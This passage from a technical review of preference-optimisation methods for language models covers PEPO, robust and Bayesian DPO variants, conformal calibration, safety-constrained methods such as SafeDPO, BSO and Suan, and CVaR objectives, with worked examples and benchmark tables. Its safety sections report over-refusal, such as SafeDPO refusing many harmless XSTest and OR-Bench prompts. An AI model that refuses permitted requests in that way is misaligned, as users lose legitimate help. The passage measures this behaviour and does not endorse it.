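PEPO cannot list every possible response, so it uses rejection sampling. One policy proposes a response, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the proposing policy's own. If policy 1 proposes b, PEPO accepts it 20% of the time, and if policy 1 proposes a or c, PEPO always accepts it. Overall, PEPO accepts 60% of proposals, which is the total of the "Lowest" column, so the acceptance rate measures how much the policies agree.

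A faster version works token by token and rejects nothing. At each step, it takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each possible next token, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. This is more pessimistic than rejection sampling, which uses the lowest probability of the whole answer. Suppose one policy gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both policies give the whole answer a probability of 0.09, so rejection sampling uses 0.09. The token version uses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 before rescaling.

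### What the theorem guarantees

The theory relies on concentrability, which measures how well a dataset covers the responses that a policy would choose. For a comparison policy π*, the single-policy coefficient is

C* = average over prompts of the sum over responses y of π*(y|x)² / π_data(y|x),

where π_data(y|x) is the probability that the data collection produces response y. The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of this quantity for any policy at all.

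In one of the paper's simulations, three responses make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the data, and the second is the best. A policy that always picks the best response has a coefficient of 1 / 0.93 ≈ 1.08. The all-policy coefficient covers the worst case, a policy that always picks the rarest response, so it is 1 / 0.03 ≈ 33. DPO's guarantees depend on the larger number, since an overestimated reward can lead the policy to favour a response that raters have hardly seen.

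PEPO's guarantee depends only on C*. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall against π* on RLHF's objective, measured with the true reward, is at most about

√(C* × exp(R) × X × A² × log(1/δ) / N),

where rewards range from 0 to R, X is the number of prompts, A is the number of responses and N is the number of comparisons. The full statement includes further logarithmic factors and powers of R.

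The proof first shows that, with enough policies, at least one is likely to underestimate any given reward gap, so the lowest estimate is a safe lower bound. Using this bound keeps PEPO from favoring rare responses because their rewards are overestimated, so only errors on the responses that π* uses still matter. Those errors shrink as N grows but increase with L, because each policy learns from less data. The best L is therefore the smallest one that keeps the lower bound safe.

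The theorem requires at least 3.5 × log(X × A² / δ) policies, which comes to 19 for a single prompt with three responses and 95% confidence. The language-model experiments used only two to four. With three policies, the proof guarantees only that the chance of all three overestimating a given gap is at most 42%.

The theorem also applies only to finite tables of prompts and responses, in which a policy can set every probability separately. For text, A² is so large that the bound is not useful. Because of the factor exp(R), widening the range of rewards from 5 to 10 multiplies the required data by 148, and other researchers have conjectured that no method that learns from a fixed dataset can avoid this. The proof assumes that each policy can match the shifted win rate of every pair at once. With three or more responses this is generally impossible, because there are more pairs than free reward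 gaps.

### Win rates over repeated training

Barla and colleagues trained four language models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback dataset. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they used Llama-3-70B to compare each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's answers. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell sharply, which is the over-optimisation earlier studies had found. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off with at least three policies on the Llama model and at least two on the 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more policies lowered the win rates of two models, as the theory predicts.

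Stopping DPO training when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest would not have given the best win rate. The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch. Chi-squared preference optimisation and DPO with a supervised term are two other cautious methods.

| Model | PEPO, token by token | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
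| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO's lead is several times the standard errors, which are about 1.5 percentage points. But each method was trained only once, so these errors cover variation between prompts and not between training runs. Each PEPO policy also trains on only a fraction of the data per epoch, so it takes fewer training steps than DPO, which may explain some of PEPO's stability.

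It is also unclear how much the results depend on pessimism. One variant replaces the lowest probability with the average minus η standard deviations. Its guarantee requires η = √(L − 1) for L policies, or about 1.4 for three, but the team found that 0.1 worked better. Much of the benefit might therefore come from averaging several policies.

### Running costs and the option to abstain

Training the ensemble takes no more compute than DPO. With four policies on four processors, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.90 hours, compared with 3.61 hours for one policy on one processor. Generation takes more compute because every adapter has to evaluate every token, although sharing the language model keeps memory use low.

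Generating and judging the 805 answers took about 1.25 hours on an A100 processor with the token version and about 80 hours with rejection sampling. The variant based on averages accepted about 80% of proposals and took about 4 hours.

PEPO's combined policy is a rule for sampling from several trained models rather than a single model, so developers cannot train it further. It could serve as the last stage of a recipe like Ministral 3's, but it would not fit Olmo 3's, where reinforcement learning follows DPO.

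The paper suggests using disagreement between policies to make a model answer "I do not know" whenever rejection sampling fails after a set number of attempts. This idea is untested. In the paper's timings, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 attempts, so the rule would have made the model decline most requests. Small differences between policies at each token multiply over a long answer, so a low acceptance rate may reflect the answer's length more than uncertainty about what people want.

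### Caution without counting the evidence

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a second penalty to RLHF's KL penalty. This penalty depends on the square of π / π_ref, so it becomes severe when a policy makes a rare response common. The loss keeps DPO's form, but the implicit reward becomes

beta × (π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref)).

Suppose beta is 1, one response keeps its reference probability, and another has a reward 5 points higher. DPO makes the second response 148 times as likely as it is under the reference model, whereas chi-squared preference optimisation makes it 4.5 times as likely.

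Chi-squared preference optimisation uses the reference probability as a stand-in for the amount of data, which works if the reference model wrote the responses. In the three-response simulation, it beat DPO when the reference model gave each response the same share as the data did. When the reference model instead had a 99.95% preference for a poor response, the chi-squared method failed because the best response was too rare to gain much probability, but PEPO still found it. UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, including GPT-4, so the win rates above were also measured outside the conditions that the chi-squared method's theory assumes.

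DPO with a supervised term adds −w × log π(preferred response) to the loss, where w is a small weight. A similar term stopped refusals from falling in the refusal experiment. In the theory behind the supervised term, an opponent picks the reward that makes the policy look worst compared with a baseline policy, but is penalized for contradicting the comparisons. The supervised term keeps the policy near that baseline.

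Both methods have guarantees that depend on C* and, unlike PEPO's, extend beyond finite tables. But developers must know the distribution that produced the responses, or have a policy that covers it well. Unless they also know C* in advance, the amount of data they need grows at least with the square of C*.

### Distributionally robust DPO

Like the cautious version of reward model distillation, robust versions of DPO train for the worst case within a set of plausible rewards or labels. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response an uncertainty radius κ and lower its reward by that amount. The resulting policy is proportional to

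DPO's probability × exp(−κ / beta),

so developers can adjust a finished DPO policy without retraining it.

The radius comes from a network that links responses by how many times raters compared them. If raters compare a with b 1,000 times and b with c 10 times, c's radius is about twice that of the others. With two responses, the radii are equal and cancel, so the adjustment changes nothing.

In a simulated grid with safe and risky actions, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke constraints 73% less often. On a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues used a different score, based on how strongly the policy preferred one recorded response over the other. Accuracy stayed at 58%. This score measures how close the policy is to having no preference, but a policy can strongly prefer one response even where few comparisons exist.

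Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, vary only the labels. Earlier robust versions of DPO also let the prompts and responses vary, which could make training guard against texts that hardly ever occur. If q is the recorded share of raters who prefer a response, their method, DPO-PRO, trains on the worst share within

√(ρ × q × (1 − q))

of q, where the developer chooses ρ. For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.04, the worst share is 0.61. Setting ρ to one divided by the number of comparisons would make this distance one standard error. Kim and colleagues instead treat ρ as a fixed setting, because they aim at inconsistent or mistaken judgements that more data would not remove. If each pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, the distance is zero and the method is identical to DPO.

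The table applies these methods to the earlier example with two responses, where beta is 1 and the reference model picks each response equally often. The PEPO rows show one policy trained on all the comparisons, before any combining.

| Method | Share of a after 7 wins in 10 | Share of a after 700 wins in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 70% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 70% | 70% |
| Uncertainty radius from the comparison network | 70% | 70% |
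| Chi-squared preference optimisation | 61% | 61% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.04 | 61% | 61% |
| PEPO, shift from the theory | 58% | 70% |
| PEPO, constant shift from the experiments | 69% | 69% |

Here, only PEPO's theoretical shift depends on the amount of evidence. In the full method, the separate policies would also differ more after ten comparisons than after a thousand, which is why splitting the data matters.

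### Bayesian treatments of the policy

A Bayesian method would go further and give a probability distribution over all the policies that could explain the comparisons. There is little evidence for such distributions over DPO-style policies, and several methods with Bayesian derivations still return a single best estimate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) interprets DPO as finding the most probable policy under a prior that favours the reference model. The match isn't exact, because such a prior would add a KL term that DPO's loss lacks. *MaPPO* (2025) also estimates a most probable policy, using prior knowledge. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) infers a distribution, but over which of several expert policies should account for a response.

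The closest working example, *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026), learns from numerical scores instead of comparisons. It trains up to 16 policies, each with an implicit reward that has to match observed scores. For each policy, every training example gets a random whole-number weight that averages 1, so about 37% of examples drop out and some count twice or more. The spread of the implicit rewards across the policies approximates the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

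The policies differ only in small adapters on the final layer. An ensemble of sixteen added 7.7% to running time and 16.8% to memory use in one test. On molecular design tasks, the variance between the policies' implicit rewards correlated almost perfectly with their squared errors.

A strong correlation shows that the policies disagree most where they are most wrong, but it would be just as strong if every variance were ten times too small. Menet and colleagues also acknowledge that sharing so many parameters may make the approximation worse. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) had found that adapter-based reward models were too alike to give satisfactory uncertainty estimates unless they were trained to differ.

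POETS uses uncertainty in the opposite way from PEPO. It picks one policy at random for each new attempt, so it explores options that might turn out well. This suits a search for new proteins better than a safety-critical assistant, because a failed attempt at a protein does little harm.

Developers could apply the same random weighting to DPO. In the seven-in-ten example, the fitted gaps would then vary by roughly 0.7, close to the standard error. Developers could also use the method in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), which applies a Laplace approximation to adapters after ordinary training and leaves the trained model unchanged. Adapters have far fewer parameters than the whole model, so this avoids much of the memory problem. Neither method has yet had a convincing test on a policy trained with DPO.

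### Cautious behaviour and calibrated numbers

A hospital that wants to know when to consult a doctor needs a number it can check against outcomes. PEPO's acceptance rate cannot be interpreted this way. The uncertainty radius has the right form, but its formula contains an unspecified constant, so developers have to tune its size. A policy's own output probabilities are no substitute either. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO makes them overconfident, because DPO's loss rewards ever larger gaps between responses.

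Training that accounts for uncertainty can improve calibration somewhat. *TUR-DPO*, which gives less weight to uncertain pairs, reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for DPO. These figures measure confidence in answers. The paper uses its uncertainty score to weaken unreliable updates, not to estimate calibrated probabilities, and it advises against using the resulting models for medical diagnosis or legal advice.

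Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, come closest to a calibrated measure of uncertainty. They use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold on held-out data so that predictions are wrong no more often than a chosen rate. They train an ordinary DPO policy on some of the comparisons, then use separate comparisons to measure how improbable each rater's choice was under the policy. For a new pair, they keep every outcome probable enough to pass the threshold, which may be "a wins", "b wins" or both. If the threshold covers 96% of the held-out choices, the outcomes they keep include the rater's choice at least 96% of the time.

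The next step converts the remaining outcomes into a range of reward gaps. Suppose the developer wants the true gap to lie in this range at least 80% of the time. If only "a wins" remains, the range is every gap above log 4 = 1.39, meaning at least 80% of raters would choose a. If both outcomes remain, any gap is possible. The final policy trains on the worst case in each range, so its target is an 80% preference in the first case and 50% in the second.

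The 80% is an average over prompts, so the ranges could be wrong much more often on an unusual group of requests. It also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. If the model's preference probabilities are off by 4 percentage points on average, the permitted error rate in this example rises from 20% to 40%. Strict settings may also leave both outcomes open for many pairs, so the user learns nothing about the gap. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting caution can bias the policy no matter how many unlabelled examples they add.

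A version for rankings was tested on Qwen3-8B with six responses per prompt, which can be ordered in 720 ways. It ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. At the same target coverage, its sets of plausible rankings were 2.8% smaller than both DPO's and those of a method adapted from *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026), which uses conformal estimates to weight the training pairs.

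The researchers could include plain DPO in that comparison because they calibrated every policy separately on 1,500 held-out rankings. A hospital could calibrate an existing DPO policy the same way, without retraining it or building a reward model, and get prediction sets with a guaranteed average error rate. The sets would predict which response a rater prefers, but a wide set could mean either that raters disagree or that the policy has seen too little data. The guarantee would no longer hold if patients' questions or the answers being compared came to differ from those in the calibration data.

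## Safety constraints added to direct training

A policy that predicts raters' choices perfectly can still be unsafe, because the answer people prefer may be dangerous. Suppose a patient asks how to stop taking a strong medicine quickly. One answer gives a precise but dangerous schedule, and another explains why the dose should fall slowly. A rater who judges helpfulness may choose the first. If raters weigh helpfulness and safety together, a developer cannot tell whether an answer lost because it was harmful or because it was badly written. A comparison also ranks answers only against each other, so when both are dangerous, one is still preferred, and the label does not show that the model should give neither.

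Safety researchers collect a second kind of label and train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

### Limits on average harm

Let c(x, y) be the cost of response y to prompt x, positive if the response is harmful and zero or negative if it is acceptable. The strict version of the problem is to maximise RLHF's usual objective subject to

c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy can give.

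Nobody can check every possible response, so most methods limit the average cost rather than the cost of each response. This means safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses each have a cost of −1 and 10 each have a cost of 9, the average is zero, so a policy that gives harmful answers 10% of the time can still meet a limit of zero.

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the average cost of a policy's answers. Developers train a cost model alongside the reward model, then use PPO to maximise reward − λ × cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Both models give point estimates, but developers can test the cost model before any policy learns from it, change the limit without collecting new labels, and later use the same model to screen answers.

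*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaces PPO with DPO. Each response gets a combined score of reward − λ × cost, and the higher-scoring response in each pair wins. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The safe answer wins only when λ is above 2/3. Binary labels don't include these reward and cost values, so constrained DPO still needs separate reward and cost models to label its pairs, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BSO*. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves much higher rewards than a Safe RLHF approach under the same constraint and provides a safety guarantee that DPO lacks.

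A simple calculation shows what such a guarantee can cover. Methods that adjust the policy and the multiplier in turn are called primal-dual. After each round they set

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − limit)),

where η is a step size. If λ starts at zero, adding up these steps over T rounds gives

average excess cost over the T rounds ≤ final λ / (η × T).

With η = 0.1, 100 rounds and a final λ of 2, the excess is at most 0.2. If λ stays bounded, this limit shrinks towards zero as training continues. This is a proved bound on constraint violation, but it applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, and to cost as estimated by the cost model. If that model underestimates the average cost by 0.5, the true excess could be as high as 0.7. The bound also doesn't limit the harm of any single answer.

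### SafeDPO and the swapped pair

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict version of the safety constraint, which limits every response. It uses helpfulness preferences and a yes-or-no safety label for each response, without a reward or cost model.

The derivation leaves the reward of each safe response unchanged and sets the reward of each unsafe response to minus infinity. RLHF's exact solution multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward / beta), which is zero for an unsafe response. The best policy is therefore the ordinary RLHF policy with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose beta is 1, the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and their rewards are 2 for the dangerous schedule, 1 for the careful explanation and 0 for a bare refusal. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% under ordinary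 RLHF, and 0%, 73% and 27% with the constraint.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a finite reward always beats one with a reward of minus infinity. Developers can build this into the data with three rules:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

Ordinary DPO on the new pairs then targets the constrained policy. Suppose that in ten comparisons, raters choose the dangerous schedule seven times and the careful explanation three times. DPO would give the dangerous schedule a 70% share. SafeDPO swaps the seven pairs and keeps the three, so all ten labels now favour the careful explanation. The fit to these labels keeps improving as the reward gap grows, so the ideal policy never gives the dangerous schedule. IPO's developers treated this kind of infinite gap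 as a fault in DPO, but here it is the intended result.

In practice training stops long before the gap is infinite, so SafeDPO adds a margin Δ to speed it up. For a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes

−log σ(implicit reward gap − Δ).

When the safe response leads by 5, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.007, but adding a margin of 10 raises the weight to 0.99. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal policy, because the gap is infinite. They also suggest that the same recipe works for other direct methods with the same guarantees. That cannot be true of IPO, because its loss has a finite target, so an unsafe response would keep some probability and a margin would change how much.

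The proof that the constrained policy is the right target assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ for every prompt. The second assumption is mild, since a model can always refuse. The proof replaces minus infinity with a finite penalty C and shows that unsafe responses have a total probability of at most ε once C reaches

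range of rewards + beta × log((1 − δ) / δ) + beta × log((1 − ε) / ε).

If rewards span 5 points, beta is 1 and δ is 10%, a penalty of 14.1 keeps unsafe responses below 0.1%.

This result applies to the ideal policy, not to a language model trained on 27,000 pairs. The data include safety labels only for recorded responses, and the model has to generalise to the rest. When both recorded responses to a prompt are unsafe, SafeDPO drops the pair, so training does nothing directly to make either response less likely.

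### When a safety label is wrong

SafeDPO treats every safety label as certain. An answer that 60 of 100 labellers consider unsafe may get the same label as one that all 100 consider unsafe, so the data don't record how much the labellers disagreed or how much evidence there is for the label.

The table uses the two-answer example to show how mistakes in safety labels affect a's share under the best-fitting policy. Raters again choose answer a over answer b 70% of the time, beta is 1, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. Answer b is safe and correctly labelled. The table compares labels that are all correct with labels that are wrong about a in one comparison out of five, whichever answer the rater preferred.

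| Answer a | Safety labels for a | No margin | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | All correct | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | One in five misses the danger | 14% | 0.001% |
| Safe | All correct | 70% | 70% |
| Safe | One in five wrongly reports danger | 56% | 45% |

By the theorem, the margin makes no difference when the labels are perfect. When labellers make mistakes, it nearly eliminates dangerous answers that they sometimes miss, but it also suppresses good answers that they sometimes flag by mistake. Labellers are most likely to wrongly flag answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, so this may be one reason why models trained this way refuse too often.

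### SafeDPO's measured safety

Kim and colleagues used SafeDPO, which needs no cost model during training, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Each entry in the dataset records which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer and whether each one is safe. The researchers still used a separate cost model for testing, and it judged about 97% of the model's answers to some 3,000 prompts to be harmless. GPT-4 judged all the answers harmless. Across models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model judged between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers harmless.

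Most of the improvement came from swapping pairs. The harmless rate was already high without the margin, and adding the margin did not make ordinary DPO comparably safe. A margin of 50 made answers less helpful.

Five people also rated two answers from each model to 100 of the test questions. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497, and the starting model scored 0.43 and 0.868. GPT-4, by contrast, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 favours safer answers even when asked only about helpfulness.

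A second test used XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers. SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
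| DPO without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Deleting the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe helped far less than swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Deletion only stops training the model toward those unsafe answers, while swapping also trains it against them. SafeDPO was the safest method in the table, but it also refused the most harmless requests, at least three times as many as any other method.

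### BSO and the size of the penalty

Nguyen and colleagues criticise SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic and derive it from a finite penalty. If the reward of an unsafe response falls by C, the best policy satisfies

π(a) / π(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × (odds that raters prefer a to b)^(1 / beta) × exp(−C × (s(a) − s(b)) / beta),

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. In the seven-in-ten example, with an unsafe a, a safe b and a beta of 1, a penalty of 3 reduces a's share from 70% to 10%, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.01%.

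Their method, Bregman safety optimisation (BSO), trains the policy to match this ratio. BSO can measure the mismatch with any of a large family of convex functions, each of which gives a different loss. One choice gives SafeDPO's loss, with C as the margin. Nguyen and colleagues prove that every loss in the family leads to the same ideal policy if the model is flexible enough and the data cover every response.

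The theorem doesn't quite describe the method they tested. The theorem assumes the raters' original labels, for which the best gap is finite. A large C makes training unstable, so the practical version swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, and also applies a margin. After the swap, every label on a mixed pair favours the safe response, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and the ratio above is no longer the target.

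In practice, BSO differs from SafeDPO in how strongly mixed pairs affect training. At the start of training with C = 5, SafeDPO gives a mixed pair a weight of 0.99 and BSO's preferred loss gives it about 100, while both give other pairs 0.5. At C = 30, the value used in the main experiments, BSO's formula gives a mixed pair a starting weight of about 10^15. Training caps the overall size of each update, so when a batch includes a mixed pair, the other pairs may have almost no effect.

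In tests on both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, BSO nevertheless combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than supervised training, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. DeepSeek-V4, as a second judge, also ranked it first on both measures for the Llama model. The result depends on careful tuning. On the smaller model, harmlessness dropped at penalties of 40 or more, and both measures collapsed when the setting that amplifies mixed pairs rose from 0.2 to 0.6. At the best setting, BSO was only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO.

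### Suan and the cost of excess caution

Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, pushes less hard on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Its loss is

−log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) + τ) + beta × sum over both responses of log cosh(½ × log(π / π_ref)).

The margin τ has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's. With τ = 1, the weight of a pair is only 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely, and it falls further as the preferred one becomes more likely. The second term penalizes drift from the reference model. With the recommended beta of 0.1, and a reference model that gives both responses the same small probability, the two terms balance when the safe response is about 13 times as likely as the unsafe one. Suan therefore makes unsafe responses less likely but does not push their probability to zero.

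The table shows average results for the eight models that Cherednichenko and Klypa trained, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound harmful. MT-Bench contains general questions, and an AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench | Answer quality, MT-Bench |
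|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.8 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.1 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.0 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

Suan gave more than twice as many harmful answers as SafeDPO but refused about a fifth as many harmless requests. Which is better depends on the use. Suan's balance might suit a public chatbot but might not suit a system that answers questions about dangerous pathogens.

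SafeDPO reduced quality much more in some models than in others. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 33.2% after SafeDPO training, while Qwen-3's barely changed. Suan kept both models close to their starting scores. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Suan, because its developers tuned it partly on benchmarks that they also used for the final evaluation, and ran the other methods with their published settings. The evidence for excess refusals is stronger, because SafeDPO's own developers found them too.

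All these rates are averages over many kinds of harm. If a category makes up 2% of requests, a model could answer half of them harmfully and lower its overall harmless rate by only one percentage point. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cat-DPO* that models trained with one safety signal can look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. Their method sets a separate constraint and an adaptive margin for each category of harm.

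### Safety labels for robot control

Constraints are harder to enforce in control tasks, where harm builds up over many steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* presents PreSa, which adds safety labels to contrastive preference learning. Raters compare pairs of clips for performance and separately mark each clip as safe or unsafe.

PreSa gives each clip a score, the discounted sum of beta × log(π / π_ref) over its actions. A clip scores highly if training has made its actions more likely. The policy then minimises the CPL loss subject to

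average over clips of σ(y × (score − average score)) ≥ δ,

where y is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. A safe clip that scores 3 above the average contributes σ(3) = 95%, and so does an unsafe clip that scores 3 below it. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier grows while the policy misses the target, but there is no cost model.

The researchers define acceptable policies as those that reach δ on every clip, but the training problem requires only the average to reach δ. With δ at 0.95, a policy could give one clip in twenty entirely the wrong score and still satisfy the constraint.

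They also prove that, with a chosen level of confidence, the average on the training clips is close to the average on new clips from the same source. For 20,000 independent clips and 95% confidence, one part of the error bound is about 0.01. The other part depends on how flexible the policy is and could be much larger for a neural network. The bound concerns how well the policy's scores separate safe clips from unsafe ones in recorded data, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a policy which passes on the training data will, with high confidence, remain safe in use. A robot in use reaches states that depend on its own actions, and it may take actions that no clip contains.

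The experiments used 38 simulated tasks, in which robots reach goals around hazards, keep to speed limits or drive in traffic. The researchers generated 10,000 labelled pairs for each task from the true rewards and costs, and scaled the cost limit to the length of a clip. For example, if a limit of 20 applied to 1,000 steps, a 100-step clip would count as safe at a cost of 2 or less. They based the preference labels on total reward, although CPL assumes that raters judge by regret.

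The table gives average reward, then average cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 breaks the constraint. The last two methods learn from true costs instead of labels. The constrained decision transformer, a sequence model, also learns from true rewards.

| Method | SafetyGym, 21 tasks | BulletGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 |
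| Safe RLHF, adapted for control | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 |
| Imitation of clips labelled safe | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Imitation of safe runs | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |

PreSa stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with fewer than a third for Safe RLHF, though it usually earned less reward. Imitating safe runs also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks, but that method requires the true costs. Some of PreSa's failures were severe, with a cost of 5.89 times the limit on one hopping task. Its average cost over all the SafetyGym tasks exceeds the limit, while its average over the ten tasks the paper selects for its main comparison is 0.78 times the limit.

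Each task's figure is an average over three cost limits. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, PreSa's average cost was 0.72. The drone stayed well within the two looser limits, but its cost was 1.34 times the strictest one.

The setting δ is not in units of cost either, so a developer could learn what cost a given δ produces only by running the policy. On the drone task, δ = 0.85 gave a cost of 1.13 and δ = 0.95 gave 0.72. Performance also depended on the quality of the labels. Flipping 30% of the safety labels raised the cost on a ball-running task from 0.09 to 1.49.

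A smaller test used human labels for two simulated driving tasks. On average, PreSa drove safely in 85% of runs and Safe RLHF in 63%. CPL trained on a single overall preference, for which people weighed performance and safety together, drove safely in 77%. PreSa's 8-point lead over CPL supports collecting two kinds of label, but with ten runs for each of three training seeds, it amounts to two or three runs per task.

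### From measured rates to stated confidence

None of these methods has a proven limit on how often the trained policy will cause harm. Developers can set a statistical limit by testing the policy on new prompts, however they trained it. If a policy fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. SafeDPO's perfect score on 200 unsafe prompts is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 tests without a failure.

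A developer who wants this assurance for each kind of harm needs many more tests. If the 200 prompts covered ten categories equally, 20 successes in one category would rule out only failure rates above 14%. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer and that future requests resemble the test prompts. It ignores severity, so a mildly rude reply counts the same as one that recommends a fatal dose.

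## Minimising the risk of rare severe outcomes

Developers who want to prevent disasters need an objective that depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, not only on how often a policy fails. The usual choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst X% of cases, for a chosen X.

### Why averages hide disasters

Suppose every response from policy A has a cost of 1, while 95% of policy B's responses have a cost of 0 and the other 5% have a cost of 20.

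| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Share of comparisons won | 5% | 95% |

An objective based on average cost rates the two policies equally, but comparisons favour the dangerous one, B. The last row applies when raters see one response from each policy and always choose the less costly one. If they instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, with reward equal to minus the cost, B still wins 69% of the time. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, point out that minimising average harm also works badly when a response harms only a minority of users.

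*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026), which applies CVaR to image-generation-style models, uses the standard formula. For a worst fraction f, CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

η + average of max(0, cost − η) / f.

For the worst 10% of policy B's outcomes, the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 20 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 10. Developers can adjust η and the policy together during training, so they don't have to sort every outcome first.

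Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives rare disasters more weight by averaging over only the worst outcomes. Suppose a reference model gives a disastrous response with a reward of −20 in 5% of cases, all its other responses get a reward of 0, and beta is 100, which is a very strong KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF lowers the disaster rate only to 4.1%. If developers instead maximise the average reward over the worst 5% of cases, each disaster counts 20 times as much, and the rate falls to 0.1%.

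### What comparisons reveal about severity

To calculate CVaR, developers need to know how bad the disasters are, and comparisons contain little information about this. If B's rare disastrous response lowers the reward by 10 instead of 20, B is better than A on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between A's response and the disaster is then 9, and raters choose the disaster about once in 8,100 comparisons. If it lowers the reward by 20, the gap is 19, and they choose it about once in 180 million. In 1,000 comparisons, raters would probably be unanimous in both cases.

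*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model represents preference strength only by how close the choice probability is to 0 or 1. Developers could therefore measure a large reward gap in small steps, using responses of intermediate severity. If ten steps, each a reward gap of 2, separate an ordinary response from a disastrous one, 100 comparisons per step would estimate the total gap of 20 with a standard error of about 1.

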